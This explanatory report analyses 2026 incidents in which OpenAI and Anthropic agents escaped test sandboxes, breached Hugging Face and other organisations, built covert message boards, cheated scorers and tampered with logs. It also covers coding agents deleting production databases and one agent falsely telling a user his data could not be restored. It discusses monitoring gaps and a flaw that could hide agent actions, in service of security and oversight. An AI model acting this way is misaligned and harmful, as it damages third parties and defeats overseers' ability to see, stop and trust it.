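Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them, but the case only partly matches their earlier warnings. They had worried mostly about code and research documents, and OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed source code, model weights or customer data. The alleged searches are closer to what they feared, because an engineer on the product team probably had no need to know which executives would meet Saudi ministers.

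OpenAI's defenders can also point out that its staff found the device within about two days. The published accounts do not make clear whether staff were looking for recorders or found this one by chance. Prosecutors say the engineer stopped using the AI tool on 16 September, twelve days before the recorder appeared. An alarm on the engineer's searches could have exposed the plan earlier, but it would have needed to distinguish them from those of the many employees who ask where a meeting room is.

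### How reliable is this evidence?

The emails about testing are the best-documented of the internal warnings, because the *Times* journalists saw messages. The account of the years before ChatGPT comes from five unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Their account may be accurate, but readers cannot tell what jobs they held, whether they left on bad terms, or whether some of them also spoke to the *Times*. If some did, the two investigations support each other less than they seem to.

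Several of the named critics have a commercial reason to stress how serious the flaws were. Hacktron and Cathedral both sell security work, and OpenAI became a partner of both after their break-ins. Joshua Saxe, who told the *Times* that OpenAI had focused more on beating competitors than on securing its infrastructure, is the chief technology officer of another security company. The flaws were still real, since OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed the break-ins.

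Hindsight is a bigger problem. Suppose that employees send executives 300 warnings in a year, and three of them describe problems that later cause serious harm (both figures are invented). After the disaster, journalists look for the employees who sent those three. Nobody interviews those who sent the other 297, which were mistaken, trivial or about something that never happened. The executives then seem to have missed three obvious dangers, although at the time they had no easy way to pick those three out of 300. Neither investigation reports how many warnings OpenAI received, how many it acted on or how many proved wrong, so readers can't tell whether the emails were among three messages that month or fifty.

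This doesn't excuse the executives entirely. According to the employees, they replied that the tests had to stay on schedule, which had no bearing on whether the warning was right. They did not say that the concern was mistaken or less urgent than others.

Frenkel and colleagues note that models from Google, Meta and Anthropic have also escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company, told them that OpenAI had had "very bad security" but that its competitors were not much better. No similar investigation has covered warnings inside those companies, so OpenAI may be unusually careless or may just have more former employees who talk to journalists.

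The best-known case at Google is a theft. In 2024, prosecutors alleged that a software engineer there had uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. Google noticed some of the uploads in December 2023, and when an investigator confronted him, he said he only wanted evidence of his work. Soon afterwards, the company learned that he had pitched his own start-up to investors in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Google's security department is much older than OpenAI's, but it had apparently missed the copying, which began in 2022, for more than a year. It is unclear from the case whether a colleague had tried to warn anyone.

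### How a report reaches someone who can act

Most of the people in these cases had little trouble reaching someone powerful. Aschenbrenner reached board members, and the two employees reached top executives. Only Wardle describes a report that stalled on the way, until a message to the CISO got it moving. A hotline or another reporting form would have helped him but done little for the two employees.

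Proof helped most. Hacktron's proposed change was in OpenAI's repository, so nobody could doubt that the researchers had gained access, and the company could close the hole without postponing a product. An employee who says that the company monitors its tests too little has no comparable proof until a test goes wrong. Fixing that problem also takes engineers and time that a product manager has already promised to someone else.

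A company could give such warnings some of the same force by letting its red-teamers test them. If an employee says that nobody would notice a model leaving its sandbox, a red-teamer can imitate the escape and measure how long it takes anyone to react. The test might take a few days, and executives would find its result harder to dismiss than an argument about priorities. It would also show when the employee was wrong and spare the company some unnecessary delay.

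An executive who wants to go ahead despite a warning could give written reasons to the board's safety committee, which would be as useful here as when a chief executive restarts a halted test. A log of these decisions, including warnings about harm that never happened, would show how often the answer was "we have to release on time". It would also protect executives who had rejected a bad warning for a good reason.

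None of this works if people expect to suffer for reporting problems. A CISO who calls a finding "pretty sad" in front of the people who reported it may discourage others from coming forward, and fewer of them will hear an apology made weeks later. Hacktron went on to work with OpenAI, but an employee who is treated the same way can't take the finding to another customer.

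## Did weak security contribute to the agent incidents of 2026?

Weak security contributed to all three incidents examined here, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each admitted to failures. Both relied too heavily on a single barrier around their models, and OpenAI staff who saw early signs of trouble let the work continue. It is much harder to say whether the companies had too few security staff, because neither has published how many people were on duty or how much work they had. The models' conduct also contributed, because they went beyond their tasks without being told to.

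### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using its own research environment to run ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, though it could fetch approved software from an internal service. Flaws in that service let agents leave each other messages and eventually reach the internet.

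According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in training first reached the internet this way on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the software service. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator access to the service, rebuilt it without the flaw they had identified, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

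The next day the agents got back on the internet by another route. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face attack the following day.

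OpenAI had two kinds of monitoring. Ordinary security tools monitored its networks and accounts and raised the alerts in June and July. A second system checked the models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this system did not run on these tests. The company had used it mainly for frontier training runs and for its staff's use of the models, which it considered the riskiest work. Frenkel and colleagues reported in *The New York Times* that two employees had complained to executives by email about the monitoring of tests. These emails suggest that the gap was partly due to the company's priorities.

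The people on call on 27 June had worked out that agents were using the software service as an improvised message board. Eight days later, when responders investigated the service's failure, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or why it mattered. They treated the service as compromised, repaired it and restarted the tests.

A larger team would not necessarily have helped, because somebody saw part of the problem each time. The failures were in judging how serious it was and in telling people who could act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report, published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". The company has since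 promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

The tests had more than one control, including limits on outbound traffic. But agents in many separate sandboxes used the same software service with the same credentials, so flaws in that service undermined the other protections. Hugging Face had weaknesses too. The agents found 14 working account credentials in a public dataset and exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

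The models' conduct also contributed to the incidents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not find an answer by legitimate means looked for one elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might store it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably acting without permission but carried on, while others refused to take part.

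The models behaved that way partly because of how OpenAI had set up the test. The company later found that their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A test of hacking ability can't include a filter that blocks hacking, but OpenAI could have kept an instruction to leave outside systems alone.

### Anthropic's models in outside tests

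OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests in a third-party environment. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the earliest case may have gone unnoticed for about three months.

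The test environment's internet connection had been left open by mistake. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, and in one case the invented target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking to test what the models could do.

Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews one transcript in ten (an invented rate) and three transcripts contain a break-in, it has about a 73% chance of missing all three.

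Anthropic says its "internal security posture was not a contributing factor" to these incidents. This is right in a narrow sense, because the models did not have to defeat any of Anthropic's own defences. But the company also calls the incidents "a failure of operational security" and admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

The statements are compatible only if "internal security posture" means the protection of Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic also decided who received models without the usual safeguards, what it required of the recipients and how many transcripts it reviewed. Those are security decisions too, and better ones might have prevented the break-ins or revealed them sooner.

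General neglect of security is a less convincing explanation, because Anthropic had put substantial resources into security. It had begun a company-wide hardening effort in early April but misjudged where the work was needed. By the company's own account, the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

The best evidence of a shortage of people comes from Anthropic's model training. Models train on simulated tasks, called environments, and some of these accidentally reward cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, and people had to judge each flag. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. In April it froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It suspects that the flaws it did not remove contributed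 to the incidents.

Anthropic tested the effect of such flaws by training a model on 80 environments that it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that this kind of training can cause such behavior, but not that it did so in the three real cases, where flawed environments were only part of the training.

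More reviewers might have cleared the backlog, although Anthropic also blames messy code that had built up. The reviewers probably belonged to research or safety teams, so a count of security staff would not have shown the shortage.

### Who is responsible for an outside test?

When an outside evaluator tests a model, the evaluator knows how the environment is set up, and the developer knows what the model can do and which safeguards are missing. Each can assume that the other has checked the arrangement. In the Anthropic cases, an open connection was enough to expose organisations that had not agreed to take part.

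Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and resumed them under new rules. Under these rules, evaluators should seal the environment and verify it before every test. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, state which targets it may attack, and monitor it continuously so that they can end the test if it goes beyond those targets. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

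Most of this work falls on the evaluator, and a small non-profit may have nobody whose main job is security. The rules do not mention inspections by Anthropic, so the company may have to rely on an evaluator's promise where it once relied on a configuration. Anthropic could add a second check of its own if it runs the API through which a sealed test reaches the model. It could then look for signs of trouble and cut off the model without waiting for the evaluator.

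Sealing the environment does not address incidents in which an agent was deliberately given internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 such access in a test and reported in August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's tests. According to OpenAI, the institute believes it may have contributed by not telling the agents explicitly how they were allowed to use the internet.

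In one of those cases, the OpenAI model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. OpenAI could hardly have planned for another company's agent, and that company had no control over OpenAI's model. The evaluator was probably the only party able to see both, so it needed the authority to stop either one.

### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI strengthened its research security after July, but the September incident still happened in its own training environment, which should have had no internet access. An agent trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to Mediafax.

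This time the behaviour monitoring was running. It raised an alert within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the "kill switch" failed.

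The failed shutdown explains only part of the delay, because a person was already looking at the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied here, someone should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. OpenAI has since revised its response procedures, which suggests it also saw the human response as a problem.

OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in a similar way. The monitoring had rated some of them less serious than OpenAI expected. In some cases, the assessment counted the agent as having failed to get out because it had not obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached an outside service.

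OpenAI blocked the route at two independent levels, either of which should be enough, and said it would not resume training the model. Adding a second block suggests that the company had again relied on a single layer, two months after the attack on Hugging Face exposed the same weakness. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient.

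The evidence from the September incident points to incomplete containment, a broken shutdown system and a slow decision to stop the run by hand. Low priority for security is a weaker explanation than it was for the July incident, because by September OpenAI had moved staff to security and delayed training. A lack of people to read alerts does not fit either, because the review began quickly.

### How good is the new monitoring?

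In October OpenAI described a replay of the July incident with its expanded monitoring in place. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). OpenAI believes that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity" (The Tribune, *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*).

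This is weak evidence because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. During its investigation, the company used that knowledge to make them better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. Their success on the same incident is therefore little evidence that they would detect an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats tests built from known failures as one of three kinds of evidence, each with its own limits.

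A replay also doesn't show how often a system raises false alarms. A system that raised an alert every ten minutes would have raised one within 30 minutes of the escape, but staff would soon have stopped taking it seriously. The published accounts of the replay give no false-alarm rate. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

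It is also unclear which escape the replay's lead of "more than 30 hours" was measured from. By OpenAI's timeline, agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. The shorter lead suggests that it was measured from a later event, perhaps when agents broke out of the sandbox itself on 9 July. If so, the result does not show whether the monitoring would have caught the earlier activity.

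Even a perfect alert helps only if somebody stops the agents. On 27 June the staff on call investigated an alert and let the test continue. On 20 September a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but the run continued for hours. The replay measured only how soon OpenAI would have noticed the escape, so how soon OpenAI would have ended it remains unknown.

The September alert is better evidence of detection because it came from a real incident that OpenAI had not prepared for. Detection has also become much faster in the OpenAI cases with public dates. Mediafax gives the dates for one of these cases, in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal.

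| OpenAI incident | Agents' activity | OpenAI's detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| Training run | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |

The comparison makes the newer monitoring look better than it is, because the table cannot include escapes that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and expects its review to take several months. Outsiders can also find cases first. According to The Next Web, two researchers discovered in late August that OpenAI agents had used a German-language programmers' wiki as a message board in May.

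### What outside reviewers have checked

The non-profits METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the Hugging Face incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

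The findings concentrated on the agents. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 of them used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Agents developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it and tried to tamper with logs. This helps explain why the agents persisted, but not why OpenAI's staff let them continue.

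The investigation also gives reason not to blame the incidents on weak security alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, a company that hired many more security engineers would still need models that stop when a task proves impossible.

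A second review examined OpenAI's defences more directly. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study the company's internal monitoring, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

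OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The review covered the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, so it does not confirm or refute the results of the later replay.

OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. That makes the technical account more credible, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was not fully independent. Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents.

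METR itself wants outside investigators to have more access than this, including the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search training data and interview staff, according to The Decoder. Interviews would be especially useful for understanding staffing, because logs can show when an alert arrived but not whether the person on call was overworked, thought the activity was harmless or doubted her authority to stop it.

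### How far does staffing explain the incidents?

Staffing may have been thin during the July incident. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at weekends, and the software service failed on 4 July, a national holiday. Most of the attack on Hugging Face took place on a Saturday and Sunday. Fewer people usually work at weekends and on holidays, and someone on call may hesitate to disturb a senior colleague over an ambiguous alert.

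But the dates do not show that a shortage caused the failure. Someone investigated the June alert even though it was a weekend, and on 20 September, also a Sunday, a review began within three minutes. The agents first reached the internet on a Tuesday in May, and the team that noticed something around then did not get the warning to the right leaders either.

Extra staff would probably have helped most with preparation, such as extending monitoring to OpenAI's tests, checking the evaluator's environment for Anthropic or examining more training environments. But a company with more engineers might have assigned them all to other projects, so it is hard to tell whether the companies had too few people or gave this work a low priority. Extra staff might not have changed the decision to let a test continue, because a second person on call could have agreed with the first.

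Without headcounts, the cases also can't support a useful comparison between large and small teams. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents partly because they looked for them. A company with a weaker team might have found nothing and appeared safer.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by telling an outside investigator how many alerts its on-call staff handled in the weeks before the attack and how many people shared the work. A shortage of staff would be a good explanation for the advice to continue if the person who assessed the alert on 27 June had two hundred other alerts waiting, but if only three were waiting, the problem was more likely to be training, judgement or authority.

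## Can a small security team oversee agents that run important systems?

A small security team can oversee thousands of agents only if software resolves nearly all alerts and the agents lack permission to do permanent damage. People cannot watch that many agents directly. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Even a single agent can act too fast for people to stop it. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

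### What changes when agents hold production credentials

When an agent holds credentials for production systems, the live systems that customers use, security staff have very little time to stop a mistake. OpenAI's monitoring took 15 minutes to raise its alert in September 2026, and a nine-second deletion could happen 100 times in that period.

Rare mistakes also become regular when a company runs many agents. If each agent made one serious mistake in ten years of continuous work (an invented rate), a company running 30,000 of them would have about eight serious mistakes a day.

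An employee who starts an agent under her own account, to avoid waiting for a separate one, gives it all her permissions. These may include administrator rights that she uses carefully and only twice a year, but that the agent can use at any step.

The logs may then show only her name, so investigators have trouble telling her actions from the agent's. Several companies can also share responsibility. The nine-second deletion involved the company that lost its data, the maker of the coding tool, the developer of the model and the cloud provider, and each could have done something to prevent it.

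### Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

Replit sells a platform that lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing the platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. But these were only instructions, and the agent could still run commands on the live database.

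Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent months rebuilding records that still existed. Security staff should inspect the affected system rather than rely on an agent's description of what it did. They should not rely on the agent's statement that it had panicked either, because a model writes such explanations after the event and they may not describe what caused the action.

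#### Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing service for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. These engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

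Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account uses). It said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customer enquired about it. The company has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

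The two accounts are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to delete. An engineer with the same role could have done the same, but might have hesitated to delete a live system to repair it. Amazon also says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, so presumably someone either changed that setting or approved the action.

A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that AI tools had caused at least two outages, which were small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It made a narrower claim to the newspaper, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

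Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute in March 2026. A briefing note for engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon replied that only one of the recent outages it reviewed involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki. It denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

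Staffing may also have mattered. The *Financial Times* article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that several Amazon engineers blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents. Their impressions are weak evidence about what caused the outages, and concern engineering teams rather than the security team. But an engineer busy with emergencies has less time to check an agent's work.

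#### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found mismatched credentials during a routine task. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This single request deleted the production database and its backups, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

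The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent had found an access token elsewhere in the system and that nothing limited what the token could do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead describes access granted to the agent through a key. In both accounts, the deletion went through without anyone having to confirm it. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment.

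After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, some rental firms could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*. PocketOS first restored a backup with significant gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days after the deletion.

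The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. Other developers said PocketOS may have made mistakes too. Nearly everything public about the case comes from Crane. He said he had contacted lawyers, which gives him a reason to stress other companies' failings.

#### Similar mistakes elsewhere

Other agents have also mistaken live systems for disposable ones. The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his website's database after a setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to treat the live system as safe to delete. He recovered the data with help from AWS and said he had relied too much on the agent, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. In July 2026 a newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 5, still confused a production database with a test one, and backups saved only part of the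 data, the Russian site SecurityLab reported.

None of these cases shows that agents delete live data more often than engineers do. To compare them, a company would have to publish how many changes each makes to production systems and how many of those changes go wrong. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has not published these figures.

### How AI companies use AI for security

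OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on AI to monitor their systems. According to Brockman, OpenAI's models sort almost all its initial alerts, and the company increasingly connects these alerts to "bounded automated responses", while people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. He gives no examples of these responses or decisions. A bounded response might be cutting one laptop off from the network, while a person might decide whether to shut down a training cluster.

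OpenAI also uses models to search its own systems for weaknesses, such as accounts with too many permissions. It tries not to just give people more findings to check. A tool that reports a thousand possible flaws a day makes a small team's work harder unless it also identifies which are real and helps fix them.

Brockman recommends that companies wanting to automate their own alert reviews start with alerts that staff have already resolved. An agent with read-only access reviews these alerts and recommends what to do, while a person makes every decision. The company can then compare the recommendations with what staff decided at the time. If the results are good, the agent can start to review code changes, then assess live alerts, and finally close narrowly defined kinds of false alarm by itself.

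Anthropic similarly wrote that its infrastructure was growing so quickly that security had to grow with it and could not "operate at a fixed capacity". It now automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. This review could catch a change that would delete a live database, but only if the agent makes the deletion through that code. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to the cloud provider, so a code review would have missed it.

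Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a broader goal for 1 January 2027, which the company calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development activities, and it plans to use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by employees and agents. Investigators could then trace an action across several systems, which would help with the problem of shared responsibility. The records would also be very valuable to a spy, so Anthropic will have to protect them about as well as the work they describe.

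### How many people would it take to review 30,000 agents?

A calculation shows why these companies automate. It uses Anthropic's 30,000 agents, but the other figures are invented. If each agent takes 100 actions an hour, together they take three million. If monitoring flags one action in 10,000, it produces 300 flags an hour. At ten minutes per flag, each hour's flags take 50 hours to review, so the company needs 50 reviewers on shift. Keeping each post filled around the clock takes 4.2 people, for a total of 210.

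| | People review every flag | Software settles 95% of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for people, per hour | 300 | 15 |
| Reviewers needed on shift | 50 | 2.5 |
| Staff for round-the-clock cover | 210 | About 11 |

Eleven people is a minimum, because it doesn't allow for holidays or for several flags arriving together. Under a standard queueing model with random arrivals, a flag would wait about 14 minutes on average with three reviewers on shift. A fourth reviewer would cut the wait to about two minutes, but keeping four on shift requires a team of 17.

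Automatic triage also makes the reviewers' work more useful. Suppose that one flag in 1,000 is truly dangerous. A reviewer who reads 48 unfiltered flags in an eight-hour shift sees a dangerous one about once every 21 shifts, so she may stop expecting to find any. If software removes 95% of the flags and keeps nearly all the dangerous ones, she sees one almost every shift.

But the software's mistakes matter more, because nobody reads the flags it dismisses. In this example, about seven dangerous flags arrive each day. If the software wrongly dismisses 2% of them, the company misses about one a week. A team of 210 would also miss some, and possibly more, but a company that relies on software needs to know how often the software is wrong.

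Anthropic appears to rely on automation even more heavily than this, judging by its reported figures. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action by the company's agents before it runs. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A separate system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these go to people.

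At ten minutes each, 100,000 transcripts would take more than 400 full-time staff a week to read, while 50 would take one person a little over eight hours. The software therefore decides 99.95% of the flagged cases without a person reading the transcript. This may be sensible if the system deliberately flags anything slightly unusual, but Anthropic's figures don't include how many of the other 99,950 transcripts a person should have seen.

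Checking a sample would answer only part of that question. If a reviewer reads 200 of the dismissed transcripts at random and finds nothing wrong, the error rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That could still mean up to about 1,500 errors among the 99,950 transcripts dismissed each week. A better test would be to plant imitations of dangerous behaviour among the real transcripts and count how many reach a person.

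### Anthropic's review backlog

In spring 2026, Anthropic's training environments overwhelmed the process for reviewing them. That process had grown from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training, but people still had to judge each flag, and the software raised more than they could handle.

Even a small shortfall in reviewing capacity creates a long queue. If 100 flags arrive each week and reviewers settle 80 (both figures are invented), 520 are waiting after six months. Clearing them would take six and a half weeks, even if no new flags arrived. Better detection lengthens the queue because it finds more problems for the same people to judge.

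Human judgement was also unreliable, as some reviewers dismissed correct flags. Anthropic has not explained why. The reviewers may have been rushed, or may have seen so many false alarms that they expected more. Either way, requiring a person to approve each decision did not ensure that the person examined it properly.

The company's month-long freeze in April gave reviewers time to catch up. The company also asked the people who had built the environments to test and repair them, introduced a common specification, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. It is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Many of these changes reduce the number of faults that reach reviewers, which may be easier for a small team than hiring more reviewers.

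Code review has the same problem. The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming. Suppose that a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. If an agent writes it ten times faster, the total falls from five hours to 1.4, and review takes up more than two thirds of that. Managers will then be tempted to shorten the review. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

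Hasty reviews are risky because faulty code can look correct. An executive at CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, described code from an AI assistant that might have passed a quick review but would have taken down the company's database. CodeRabbit also examined 470 proposed changes to open-source programs and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but even if agents made errors at the same rate as people, they would make more errors in total if they wrote far more code.

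### More automation or more people?

Automation is easiest to justify where someone has to react before damage occurs. Only software can check three million actions an hour and block one before it runs. It also works the same way at night as during the day, so it suits companies that cannot afford a night shift.

Automation can also find weaknesses that people miss. Anthropic built a system to attack the classifiers that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with the outsiders in its bug bounties. Anthropic reports that in 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It needed one or two days, while the bounties took weeks to months. But the company ran this test itself, and on classifiers rather than networks. Security staff often have to judge whether unusual activity matters, which is less clear-cut than whether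 an attack on a classifier worked.

The argument for employing people depends on that judgement. OpenAI's staff received alerts before the Hugging Face attack but underestimated their significance. Software could have made the same mistake, and perhaps nobody would have noticed. Someone also has to investigate new kinds of incident, talk to the team whose work has stopped, and take responsibility for restarting it.

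Monitoring software also tends to repeat its mistakes. It can miss the same attack every time, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it until someone fixes the monitor. Fifty human reviewers have different weaknesses, so one may notice an attack that another overlooks. If the monitor and the agents run on the same model, the monitor may also share the errors it is supposed to catch. A company can reduce this risk by using a different model for monitoring and adding simple fixed rules that no model can reinterpret.

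A company with thousands of agents could hire 20 people and have some of them judge the difficult cases while others test the monitors, investigate near misses and remove unnecessary permissions. Hiring 200 people to read flags would be a poor use of money. Even with automation, the company should keep someone on duty. An automatic block stops one action, but the agent may try another route, and a person has to decide whether to end the task.

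### Which permissions should a thinly staffed company withhold?

A company can reasonably let an agent use a permission unattended if the company can undo the worst the agent could do with it, or if a reliable control blocks the worst actions before they run. If nobody is on duty from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., an agent that takes 100 actions an hour will take 1,400 before anyone looks. The company should therefore withhold any permission that would let one of those actions ruin the business.

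| Permission to withhold | Reason | What the agent can have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data or rebuilding live systems | One wrong action can stop the business | Full control of a separate test copy |
| Changing or deleting backups | The company needs them after every other mistake | No access |
| Reading stored credentials, creating accounts or widening permissions | The agent could give itself any other permission | A credential for one task that soon expires |
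| Changing logs, monitoring or its own restrictions | Staff could no longer see or stop what it does | Read access to the logs it needs |
| Releasing its own changes to customers | A mistake reaches them before anyone checks it | The right to propose changes |

The systems themselves have to enforce these limits. Lemkin's freeze failed because it was only an instruction. Crane drew the same lesson from PocketOS, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". Each agent should also have its own identity, so that the logs show whether the agent or the employee who started it took an action. Larger companies need such limits too. OpenAI began tightening permissions across its research systems in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

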